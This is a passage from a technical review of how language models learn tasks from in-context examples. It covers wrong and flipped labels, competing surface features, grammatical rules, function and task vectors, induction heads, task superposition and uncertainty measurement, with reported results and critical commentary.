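Experiments inside models show more directly when the pairing of inputs and outputs matters. Bakalova and colleagues used patching on Gemma 2 2B to change only the information that passed from the demonstrations' outputs to the last position, where the model predicts its answer. They replaced it with information from prompts whose pairs were wrong but had the right types of input and output. If the task was to name a country's capital, such a prompt contained pairs like "France → London" and "Canada → Beijing".

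This led to failure on four of the five tasks (capitals, past tense, capitalisation and copying). On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy. Apparently, the examples only needed to link people with sports. Bakalova and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why wrong labels sometimes do little harm. However, they did not test the model on an ordinary prompt with wrong pairs, and the finding concerns one task in one small model.

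They do not explain why sports should differ from capitals. One possibility is that most famous athletes are known for a single sport, so "name a sport" describes the task well enough, whereas a country is associated with several cities, so "name a city" doesn't identify the capital. The errors fit this idea, since for capitals the model often still named a city, but the wrong one.

Other work suggests that different attention heads contribute to the two abilities. According to *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), the heads most involved in task recognition attend more to the demonstration labels, while those most involved in task learning focus on the query input. The paper also examined induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. These heads mainly helped the models recognise the set of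 possible labels and did little to single out the correct one.

A model can also work out an answer before choosing the word for it. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) ran models on two prompts for the same task. One used the labels "true" and "false", and the other replaced them with "cat" and "dog", respectively. They then copied the vector at the last position in the first run into the second. If the first run would have output "true" and the second "dog", a vector that carried the answer but not the word for it should change the second run's output to "cat".

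In Gemma 7B, swaps at layers 18 to 20 produced this result at least 70% of the time with nearly all the label sets. Swaps at earlier layers mostly had no effect, and swaps at later layers increasingly made the model output "true", a word from the other prompt. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The label words may therefore matter less for solving the task than for expressing the solution, at least when the examples use them consistently.

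### Labels as a list of possible answers

The set of labels can still outweigh everything else in the prompt. In Liu (2026), *In-Context Fixation*, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified short descriptions as dog or cat, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". With eight demonstrations and balanced labels, they got between 51% and 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", no model got more than 12% right, and four of the six got none right.

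These answers may not be mistakes, because the rule "always answer cat" fits all eight demonstrations and nothing else in the prompt rules it out. When one of the eight labels was "dog", which contradicts the rule, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 42%. Liu describes the drop from 42% to 0% as a near-discontinuity caused by a single additional "cat". But that "cat" also replaces the only counterexample to the rule, so a large change is to be expected. It is harder to justify an accuracy of only 42% with the counterexample in place, compared with 86% for balanced labels.

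Another experiment used nonsense words as labels, drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The four models in this test gave these five words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of answers. Liu argues that this conflicts with Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, because a mixture of nonsense labels should be uninformative.

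The conclusion about the list is convincing, but the conflict is doubtful. Although nonsense labels don't help distinguish dogs from cats, they are strong evidence of what kind of word comes next. After eight nonsense labels in a row, a ninth is a more sensible prediction than "dog".

Liu also read out the predictions of Llama 3.2 1B at intermediate layers. With all labels set to "cat", the middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly all the dog descriptions, and the upper layers reversed this. Liu interprets this as later layers overriding a correct answer. That may be right, but the result covers only descriptions of dogs, so a general bias towards the word "dog" in the middle layers would also produce it.

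These results are for base models, which are trained only to continue text. Instruction-trained models behaved similarly when they received the prompt as plain text. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, putting the prompt in the chat format it was trained on reduced the gap between balanced and identical labels to 18 points, but the effect varied between model families.

### Which feature wins when two fit equally well

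Flipped labels contradict the ordinary task. An underspecified prompt has the opposite problem, since its labels are correct for two tasks at once. Si and colleagues used such prompts, with eight examples labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, to see which of two features a model prefers. They scored the two GPT-3 models on 1,200 test items and averaged over three random sets of demonstrations. For a feature h, their measure is

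h-accuracy = (1 / |D|) Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

where D is the set of test items, on which the two features disagree, f(x) is the model's label for item x, and h(x) is the label according to the feature. The bracket counts as 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. If a model labels 900 of the 1,200 items by sentiment and the rest by length, its accuracy is 75% for sentiment and 25% for length.

The table shows how often each model followed the standard feature, which is the one the dataset's own labels record. "Entailment" means that the first of two sentences implies the second.

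| Standard feature | Rival feature | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Answer to a yes-no question | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |

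Both models almost completely ignored a final exclamation mark, which is a very superficial feature. Topic was the only feature with nearly as much influence as sentiment, and only in the base model.

There are two reasons to doubt that the base model's results on entailment show a preference for shallow features. First, it most clearly favored genre, meaning whether a text came from, say, a government document or a work of fiction. Genre affects the subject and style of a whole passage, so it is a less trivial feature than the last punctuation mark. Second, the base model may have been poor at judging whether one sentence implies another, which would have left it little choice but to use other features. Si and colleagues left out smaller models because these often did no better than chance on such tasks.

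### Attempts to change the preferred feature

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of making a model use a particular feature. They replaced the digits with meaningful label words, such as "positive" and "negative". They put an instruction at the start of the prompt. They added a short explanation to each example, such as that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. Finally, they replaced eight of the 16 ambiguous examples with unambiguous ones, in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the intended feature.

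The next table gives the average change in percentage points. The averages for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

| Change to the prompt | Towards standard feature, base | Towards standard feature, instruction-trained | Towards rival feature, base | Towards rival feature, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
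| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Unambiguous examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped the base model, as one might expect, but helped the instruction-trained model considerably. More surprisingly, when eight examples ruled out the standard feature, the instruction-trained model still followed the rival feature only 51.6% of the time on average. Explanations and label words both had a larger effect, even though neither rules out the standard feature as a contrary example does.

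Averages conceal how much depends on the feature. In the entailment dataset, the changes towards each rival feature were as follows.

| Model | Rival feature | Accuracy before | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Unambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Government or fiction | 87.9% | +3.0 | −2.2 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| Base | Government or telephone | 89.1% | +1.2 | −10.2 | +6.3 | +7.8 |
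| Base | Length | 52.3% | −2.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | +14.4 |
| Base | Negation | 41.9% | +10.3 | +6.1 | +8.2 | +12.7 |
| Base | Word overlap | 69.5% | −6.6 | −6.3 | −19.5 | −0.6 |
| Instruction-trained | Government or fiction | 28.7% | +66.8 | +42.0 | +47.7 | +37.3 |
| Instruction-trained | Government or telephone | 39.5% | +58.2 | +41.3 | +51.8 | +45.9 |
| Instruction-trained | Length | 27.3% | −4.5 | +6.8 | +26.5 | +12.8 |
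| Instruction-trained | Negation | 34.7% | −0.9 | +28.7 | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| Instruction-trained | Word overlap | 39.2% | −3.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 | +12.7 |

The instruction-trained model readily switched to genre, sorting government documents from fiction with 95.5% accuracy when given suitable label words. None of the changes raised its accuracy much above 50% for word overlap. Si and colleagues suggest that word overlap may be harder for a model to recognise. The choice of label words probably played a part too. The genre labels named the categories, such as "government" and "fiction", while the overlap labels were "yes" and "no" after the question "Overlap?", which are equally natural answers to a question about entailment.

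The models' preference for sentiment was hardest to override when the competing feature was punctuation. Even after eight examples whose labels followed the punctuation and contradicted the sentiment, the instruction-trained model still went by sentiment on 98.0% of the test items, and the base model did so on 73.1%. When the examples included explanations that named the punctuation mark, the instruction-trained model's rate fell to 50.5%. Random answers would give about the same rate, so the explanations stopped the model from consistently following sentiment but may not have led it to follow any other feature.

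Tao and colleagues borrowed several of these rival features for the same dataset and tested models later than GPT-3, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. They needed a task other than entailment that the models could perform, but for features such as word overlap and negation, only the prompt formats they tried that included an instruction gave adequate accuracy. If these models had a strong tendency to rely on shallow features, examples labelled by such a feature should have been enough without an instruction.

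### Word order and grammatical structure

Grammar can also separate a superficial rule from a deeper one. To turn "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into a question, English speakers move "have" to the front. This fits both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and a rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The first auxiliary is "have", but the correct question begins with "Haven't", the auxiliary of the main clause.

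Mueller, Webson and colleagues (*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, 2023) gave models up to eight examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, then tested them on sentences where only the grammatical rule works. They ran the same kind of test on changing verbs from past to present tense, where a model could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun.

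GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn the transformations. The other models did well on sentences like those in the examples, but varied widely on sentences for which the rules gave different answers. Size did not explain the differences. Models trained on more computer code tended to do better, and CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions. But CodeLlama also had additional training on demonstrations, so code may not fully explain its advantage.

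When a model failed to form a question correctly, it usually moved whichever auxiliary was not negated. For example, it would turn "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into a question that began with "Has". Half of the verbs in the demonstrations were negated, so the models can't have learned this rule from the prompt. Mueller and colleagues suspect a general preference for common forms, since questions more often begin with "has" than with "hasn't". In the verb tense task, most errors made the verb agree with the nearest noun, but every model followed the grammatical rule more often than not.

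They also tested whether models use shortcuts to judge entailment. The eight demonstrations came from a standard dataset, and the test pairs from one designed to expose three shortcuts. A model may predict that one sentence implies another because they share the same words, as with "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The lawyer advised the actor". It may also rely on the second sentence appearing word for word inside the first, as "The doctor danced" does in "The actor near the doctor danced", or on the second being a complete clause of the first, like "The artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the doctor ran". The first sentence doesn't imply the second in any of these pairs, so a model that relied fully on a shortcut would score 0% on them.

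| Model | Pairs with entailment | No entailment, shared words | No entailment, word sequence | No entailment, complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| PaLM 540B | 98% | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 96% | 56% | 55% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% | 98% | 86% | 88% |

Shared words alone led hardly any of these models to wrongly judge that one sentence entailed the other. When one sentence contained the other as a unit, most of the models made this error about half the time or more. text-davinci-002 scored better partly because it was more likely to answer "no" in general, and it also rejected more than a quarter of the pairs that did involve entailment.

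Asking the models to describe the grammar of both sentences before answering often worsened their performance. The score of the GPT-3.5 model code-davinci-002 fell from 81% to 59% on pairs without entailment and rose from 92% to 97% on pairs with entailment. A user who looked only at the pairs with entailment would have thought that the added reasoning helped.

### When a surface cue is good evidence

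Language models follow some surface features but not others. The layout of the prompt and the set of labels strongly affected their answers in most of these experiments. Models also relied on surface features in some judgments about pairs of sentences. In sentiment analysis, however, they almost always followed the meaning of the text rather than its punctuation or length.

Familiarity seems to be a better guide than superficiality to which feature a model will follow. People sort reviews by sentiment far more often than by their last punctuation mark, and a model's prior presumably reflects that. It also matters whether the model can compute the feature reliably. Base GPT-3 followed sentiment, which it could recognise, but not entailment, which was probably difficult for it.

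Models can also act on meaning when familiar text patterns favor a different output. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with unusual rules to models such as GPT-4o. They found that the outputs shifted toward what the rules required, though common phrasing still had a strong influence. The prompts described the languages but gave no example outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about how models learn from demonstrations.

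Relying on a surface cue is often sensible. The label "positive" after a film review is strong evidence of sentiment classification, and a few wrong labels are more likely to be careless than deliberate. Suppose that ordinary labels are 10,000 times as common as reversed ones, and that 90% of labels are correct for whichever task applies. Each reversed label then favours the reversed task by 9 to 1. After four of them, the ordinary task would still be more likely, by about 1.5 to 1, and a fifth would make the reversed task more likely. With the 32 flipped examples that Wei and colleagues used for two-label tasks, the same calculation leaves no doubt that the labels are reversed, so a reasonable preference for the ordinary task cannot fully explain why some models still answered at the level of guessing.

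Surface cues can also help with ambiguous prompts. A model can detect the kana in "onion → 玉ねぎ" without comparing the Japanese and Chinese translations, and "made" is a past form whatever the input. But the repeated word in "let → let" is just as visible and suggests copying, which is also a common fallback when a model lacks information about the task.

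## How examples add up to one task representation

A model reads many examples, but its answer comes from a single vector, at the last position in the prompt. Two research groups found that this vector contains a compact representation of the task, and that they could move this representation to another prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) called their version a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) called theirs a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*.

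Hendel and colleagues ran the simpler of the two experiments. They gave a model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy input, "Plum", and recorded the vector at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. In a second run, they gave the model only a new input, "Corn →", and replaced the vector at its arrow with the recorded one. The recorded vector could not contain the answer for corn, because corn was not in the first prompt. If the model now answers "Yellow", the vector must have represented the task.

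Across 18 tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80% to 90% of their ordinary few-shot accuracy in this way. With neither demonstrations nor the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

Another test gave the model demonstrations of one task and a vector for a different one. When the demonstrations showed verbs turning into the past tense but the vector came from a prompt with "go → going", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the next letter in the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising a letter, the model capitalised 77% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations but mostly did not, so the model had apparently done most of the work of inferring the task by then.

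### Finding the heads that carry the task

The whole vector at the last position contains more than the task. Todd and colleagues averaged this vector over many antonym prompts and added the average to prompts without examples. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To isolate the task information better, they looked for the attention heads that carry it to the last position.

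They first ran the model on ordinary prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent mapping, and ran the model again. During this second run, they replaced one head's output with its average from the ordinary prompts and measured how much the correct answer gained:

effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head restored) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

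If restoring a head raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 14%, its effect on that prompt is 4 percentage points. Averaging each head's effect over prompts and tasks gives a ranking of the heads. In GPT-J, most of the top 10 of 448 heads were in the early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the demonstrations' outputs. The function vector for a task is the sum of these 10 heads' average outputs.

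This search tests each head in separate runs, so 37 tasks, 100 prompts per task and 1,024 heads require about 3.8 million runs. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) rank the heads with only a single forward pass. They use each head's average attention between pairs of tokens in a large body of text to predict what the head would add to a position, then pick the heads whose actual output differs most from this prediction. Function vectors built from these heads work about as well as those from the causal search.

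### Injecting the vector

Todd and colleagues tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. They tried this on two kinds of uninformative prompt, one with shuffled demonstrations and one with no demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including past tense, capitalisation and English-to-French translation.

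| Model | Parameters | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Shuffled | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | Shuffled | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | No examples | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | Shuffled | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

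These figures cover only inputs the model answered correctly with ten ordinary examples, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaced the examples. The higher scores on shuffled prompts fit the earlier findings about random labels, since a shuffled prompt still shows what kind of answer to give. On 34 further tasks, with the vector and no examples, GPT-J scored 46.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 74.2%.

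The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the words 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The vector loses most of its effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it starts a computation in the layers that follow instead of supplying the answer directly. Function vectors often encode the words that a task's answers come from, but Todd and colleagues found that this information was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

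An average over many prompts can't show how a model reads one particular mixed prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a separate function vector for each prompt, by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last position. They use 20 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 70 of the 1,472 in Gemma 2 27B. They then add the vector to prompts without examples:

new vector at the last position = old vector + α × function vector

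The factor α sets the strength. For Gemma 2 2B, the strengths tested ranged from 1 to 25 at each of the first ten layers. The injection accuracy of a function vector is its accuracy at the best combination of strength and layer. This makes vectors easier to compare, because it does not penalize one for needing a different layer or strength from another. It is also optimistic, since it takes the best of many attempts and allows strengths well above the one at which the heads produced the vector.

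### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before the discovery of function vectors, induction heads were the main candidate for the mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. This is enough to continue a repeated sequence, but it is less clearly enough to complete "swim → ?" with "swam", because neither word appears earlier in the prompt.

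Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the overlap between the two groups was 5% to 15%. The scores are still related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

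This correlation affects the results when researchers disable heads. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of the top induction heads with an average, accuracy on 10-shot prompts fell more than it did for random heads. But when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, in models with more than a billion parameters accuracy fell no more than it did for random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the effects of disabling the two types widened with model size.

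The comparison may favour function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt guarded against the most direct form of this problem by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and measuring the damage on another. The result still shows that the induction pattern is a poor guide to which heads matter for these tasks.

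Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached the opposite conclusion. In one of their tasks, Llama 3 8B saw ten strings of letters labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern such as "X H X H" and "Bar" if they did not. It labelled 91.3% of new strings correctly. Disabling the top 1% of induction heads reduced this to 59.7%, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 85.9%. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to experiments that also disable function-vector heads by accident.

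That explanation is plausible but may not be complete. Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed text similar to the current token. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they disabled the heads entirely. But at the last position, this block would cut off the labels of earlier examples, where function-vector heads mostly attend, so the experiment can't separate the two types of head. The tasks also differ, because "Foo" and "Bar" have no usual meaning here and the model must copy a label from the prompt, whereas most of the tasks used to identify function-vector heads are familiar ones such as translation. Induction may matter more for arbitrary labels than for familiar tasks such as forming past tenses.

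In saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

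### Adding up the examples

A prompt with five examples produces one function vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that such a vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues tested the idea example by example. To get the vector for one example, they masked attention so that the last position could attend only to that example and the query input. They repeated this for each example in the prompt and looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector:

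v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is the function vector of the whole prompt, vᵢ is the vector from example *i* alone, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are the same for every prompt in a batch. For a batch of 100 five-shot prompts for Gemma 2 2B, five weights have to fit 230,400 numbers, because each function vector has 2,304 entries.

In Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 for every task. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.925 is an angle of about 22 degrees. The average R², the share of the variation in the real vectors that the rebuilt ones explain, was at least 0.875. Both results held whether or not the model could use contextualization, in which the representations of later examples include information from earlier ones.

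A rebuilt vector that closely matches the original in direction may still not work, because the missing part could be what the model relies on. Wang and colleagues therefore injected the rebuilt vectors into prompts without examples. These vectors recovered most of the originals' injection accuracy with contextualization intact, and a substantial part without it.

Wang and colleagues compared the fit with two baselines. In one, they scrambled the coordinates of the example vectors and randomly flipped their signs. The vectors kept their lengths and the angles between them but no longer lined up with the full vector. The cosine and R² fell to about zero, so the fit depends on the vectors' directions, not just on having several vectors to combine.

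The other baseline, which is harder to beat, rebuilds each prompt's vector using examples from other prompts for the same task. It often reached a cosine of 0.80 to 0.85 and an R² of 0.70 to 0.80. Much of a function vector is therefore common to all prompts for a task, as one would expect if it represents the task. The evidence that individual examples add up is the further improvement from using the prompt's own examples, which reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 20–30% to at most 12.5%. This improvement is clear, but smaller than a cosine of 0.925 alone might suggest.

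They also ran a preliminary check with 20 examples on two tasks. The last column shows the rebuilt vector's injection accuracy as a fraction of the original's.

| Model | Task | Contextualization | Cosine | R² | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Country to capital | Yes | 0.918 | 0.838 | 0.936 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country to capital | No | 0.866 | 0.733 | 0.975 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ambiguous past tense | Yes | 0.874 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
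| Gemma 2 2B | Ambiguous past tense | No | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.923 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Country to capital | Yes | 0.846 | 0.694 | 1.116 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Country to capital | No | 0.923 | 0.830 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ambiguous past tense | Yes | 0.910 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ambiguous past tense | No | 0.936 | 0.826 | 1.000 |

The rebuilt vectors keep at least 82% of the accuracy. But only one of the eight R² values reaches 0.875, and some are no higher than those from mismatched examples on shorter prompts. The check is therefore better evidence that a weighted sum of example vectors can get the model to do the task than that the sum captures what each of the 20 examples contributed.

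### Is the sum just a property of attention?

An attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum of value vectors, so it may seem obvious that a function vector is a sum over examples. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give an exact identity that makes this objection precise. For any head and any prompt,

output with examples = s × output without examples + contribution of the examples

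where s is the share of the head's attention that goes to text other than the examples. The "output without examples" keeps the same match scores and value vectors and only leaves the examples out of the sum.

The same reasoning applies to individual examples. Suppose a head gives three examples 30%, 30% and 40% of its attention and nothing to the rest of the prompt. If masking lets it attend only to the third example, that example gets 100%, and the head's output is that example's vector. As long as masking changes nothing else, the unmasked output is exactly 0.3 times the first example's vector plus 0.3 times the second's plus 0.4 times the third's.

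Wang and colleagues reply that masking an example may also change how the model attends to the rest, because the weights depend on query and key vectors produced by many layers of nonlinear processing. They also point out that the identity allows different weights for every prompt, whereas their fit uses one set for all prompts.

The reply is right about what needed testing, because linearity guarantees a sum for one head with fixed attention, but not that a single weight per example will work for 20 heads at once, or that the weights from one prompt will work for another. However, the prompts made stable weights more likely. Each weight belongs to a position, and in each set of ambiguous prompts the unambiguous examples always occupied the same positions, such as second and fourth. The fit therefore doesn't show that the same weights would work if the unambiguous examples were in other positions.

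Without contextualization, the weights for country-to-capital prompts rose steadily from 0.16 for the first example to 0.31 for the fifth. Contextualization changed the weights, and in ambiguous prompts it mostly moved them towards the unambiguous examples. (The published weights for one task, park to country, exactly repeat those for English to French in another column, which looks like a copying error.)

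If the weights behave like shares of attention, the model averages the examples, whereas Bayesian inference adds up their evidence. In the let/put/make prompt, equal weights would give "make → made" only a third of the function vector, and every further copied verb would dilute it. In the odds formula, the copied verbs would leave that example's influence unchanged. A model that averages can come closer to the Bayesian result only if it gives uninformative examples less weight, or if their vectors don't favour the wrong task.

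Xiong, Sinha and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector recovers much of the benefit of examples on lexical tasks and simple ones such as capitalisation, but fails on tasks that require several steps of reasoning about the input. Their method, which also rescales each head's output for the current input, did better overall. So the additivity result is about tasks that a fixed vector can represent.

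### One task or several

If example vectors add up, examples of two different tasks might produce a vector that contains both. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can carry out several tasks at once, which they call task superposition. They put 20 examples of each of three or four tasks in one prompt, in random order, and looked at the probabilities of the possible answers. One set of tasks was addition with the result in digits, English, French or Spanish, so "91 + 83 →" had four correct answers.

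In all four sets of tasks, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B each gave a non-negligible median probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The probability was split unevenly, although each task had the same number of examples. On one addition prompt, Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. It tended to give more probability to answers in digits, while Qwen gave more to answers in English words. In another set, GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to a country's capital than to its continent or its capitalised name.

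Uneven probabilities can come from learning errors, even when a model treats no task as more likely than the others. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, showed that a distribution over several possible next tokens is harder for a model to learn than one with a single answer, because it takes more capacity to store and more training to fit. Some of the difference between 52% and the expected 25% could therefore be a learning error, though that alone wouldn't explain why different models favor different tasks.

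Superposition can arise without training on mixed prompts. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on tasks that each pick out one of the eight characters in a string, with only one task per prompt. When they then mixed examples of two tasks in a prompt, the model's probabilities followed the mixture. With half the examples from each task, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about 50%.

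A prompt that mixes examples of different tasks differs from an ambiguous prompt because no single task fits all its examples. A Bayesian learner who assumed one task per prompt would not weight the tasks in proportion to their examples. If each example favours its own task by 95 to 1, six examples of one task and four of another give odds of about 9,000 to 1 for the first, not 6 to 4. The small model behaved more like a learner who expects the task to vary from line to line. Superposition on mixed prompts therefore shows that a model can keep several tasks active, but not that it does so when it is unsure which one the user intended.

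Inside Llama 3 8B, the task vectors of mixed prompts lay between those of the individual tasks, at positions that reflected the proportions of the examples. Xiong, Cai and colleagues also made their own mixtures:

mixed vector = λ × vector for task A + (1 − λ) × vector for task B

Putting such a vector into a prompt without examples made the model give probability to both tasks' answers. But irrelevant answers were more likely than with real mixed prompts, and the probabilities followed λ less closely, so interpolation explains only part of the effect.

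Additivity fits well with these results, because a weighted sum doesn't require the strongest task to eliminate the others. Wang and colleagues stress that this applies only to the stage at which the function vector forms. Later layers could still strengthen one task and suppress the rest. Todd and colleagues also found that some combinations of function vectors made a model perform a composite task instead of either task separately.

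Additivity also doesn't show whether each example contributes one reading of the task or several, because the sum would fit equally well either way. The vector from "let → let" might represent copying, past tense or a mixture of the two. If it represents only copying, the model has already chosen one reading of that example, and the sum combines these separate choices. If it represents both, the model remains uncertain until the examples are combined.

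A user sees only one answer. Xiong, Cai and colleagues report that after a model produces its first token, it tends to continue with a single task. A model that gives "swam" a probability of 55% and "swim" 45% will always output "swam" if it picks the most probable word, and the output doesn't show how close the choice was.

### When the task becomes available

The experiments so far took the function vector from the last position. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked where else in the prompt the task is present. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and wrote each example as a question and answer, marked "Q:" and "A:". They compared two tests of a token's vector: whether a simple classifier can tell from it which of 14 tasks the prompt contains, and whether moving it to a prompt without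 examples can make the model perform the task.

The classifier was almost perfectly accurate at all the formatting tokens examined, once the model had read at least one full example. These tokens are the same in every task, so the information must have come from elsewhere in the prompt. But for most tasks, vectors from these tokens had almost no effect, except the one from the colon just before the answer, which could start the task. The colon plays the same role as the tab in Wang and colleagues' prompts.

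A model may therefore encode the kind of task early in the prompt but form a usable representation only when it has to produce an answer. The classifier's success is limited evidence because many of the 14 tasks involve different words, so it could tell antonyms from capitals largely by vocabulary. This is less of a concern given that accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks with a common vocabulary. Still, telling past tense from copying when both fit the same verbs would be a much harder test.

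For 12 of the 14 tasks, more examples made the vectors at the final colon better at starting the task, roughly in step with the model's ordinary few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at both with more examples, but even after 32, the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. Counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not condense this process into a single vector.

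When an answer had several words and each required a different task, the vector at the colon supported only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between the words, just before the model needed them. Li and colleagues moved the vector of only one token at one layer, so they could have missed a representation spread over several tokens or layers. But their results suggest that a model doesn't necessarily keep one fixed representation of the task throughout its answer.

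### Measuring uncertainty about the task

Function vectors may also help to find out why a model is uncertain. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, separate two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for example when a question has two correct answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so better evidence or a better model could reduce it. In the Bayesian account, the two add up:

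total uncertainty = average uncertainty if the task were known + uncertainty due to not knowing the task

The first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Both are measured as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely answers and 0 for a certain one. If a prompt contains only "let → let" and "put → put", and copying and past tense are equally likely, the answer for "swim" is "swim" or "swam" with equal probability, so the total is 1 bit. Knowing the task would make the answer certain, so the whole bit is epistemic, and a single example such as "make → made" could remove most of it. A question with two equally good answers also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the task would not reduce it.

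Chung and colleagues estimate the first term by taking the prompt's function vector and adding it back at the last position of the same prompt. They treat the resulting prediction as one made with the task known, and its entropy as the aleatoric part. Subtracting this from the entropy of the original prediction gives the epistemic part.

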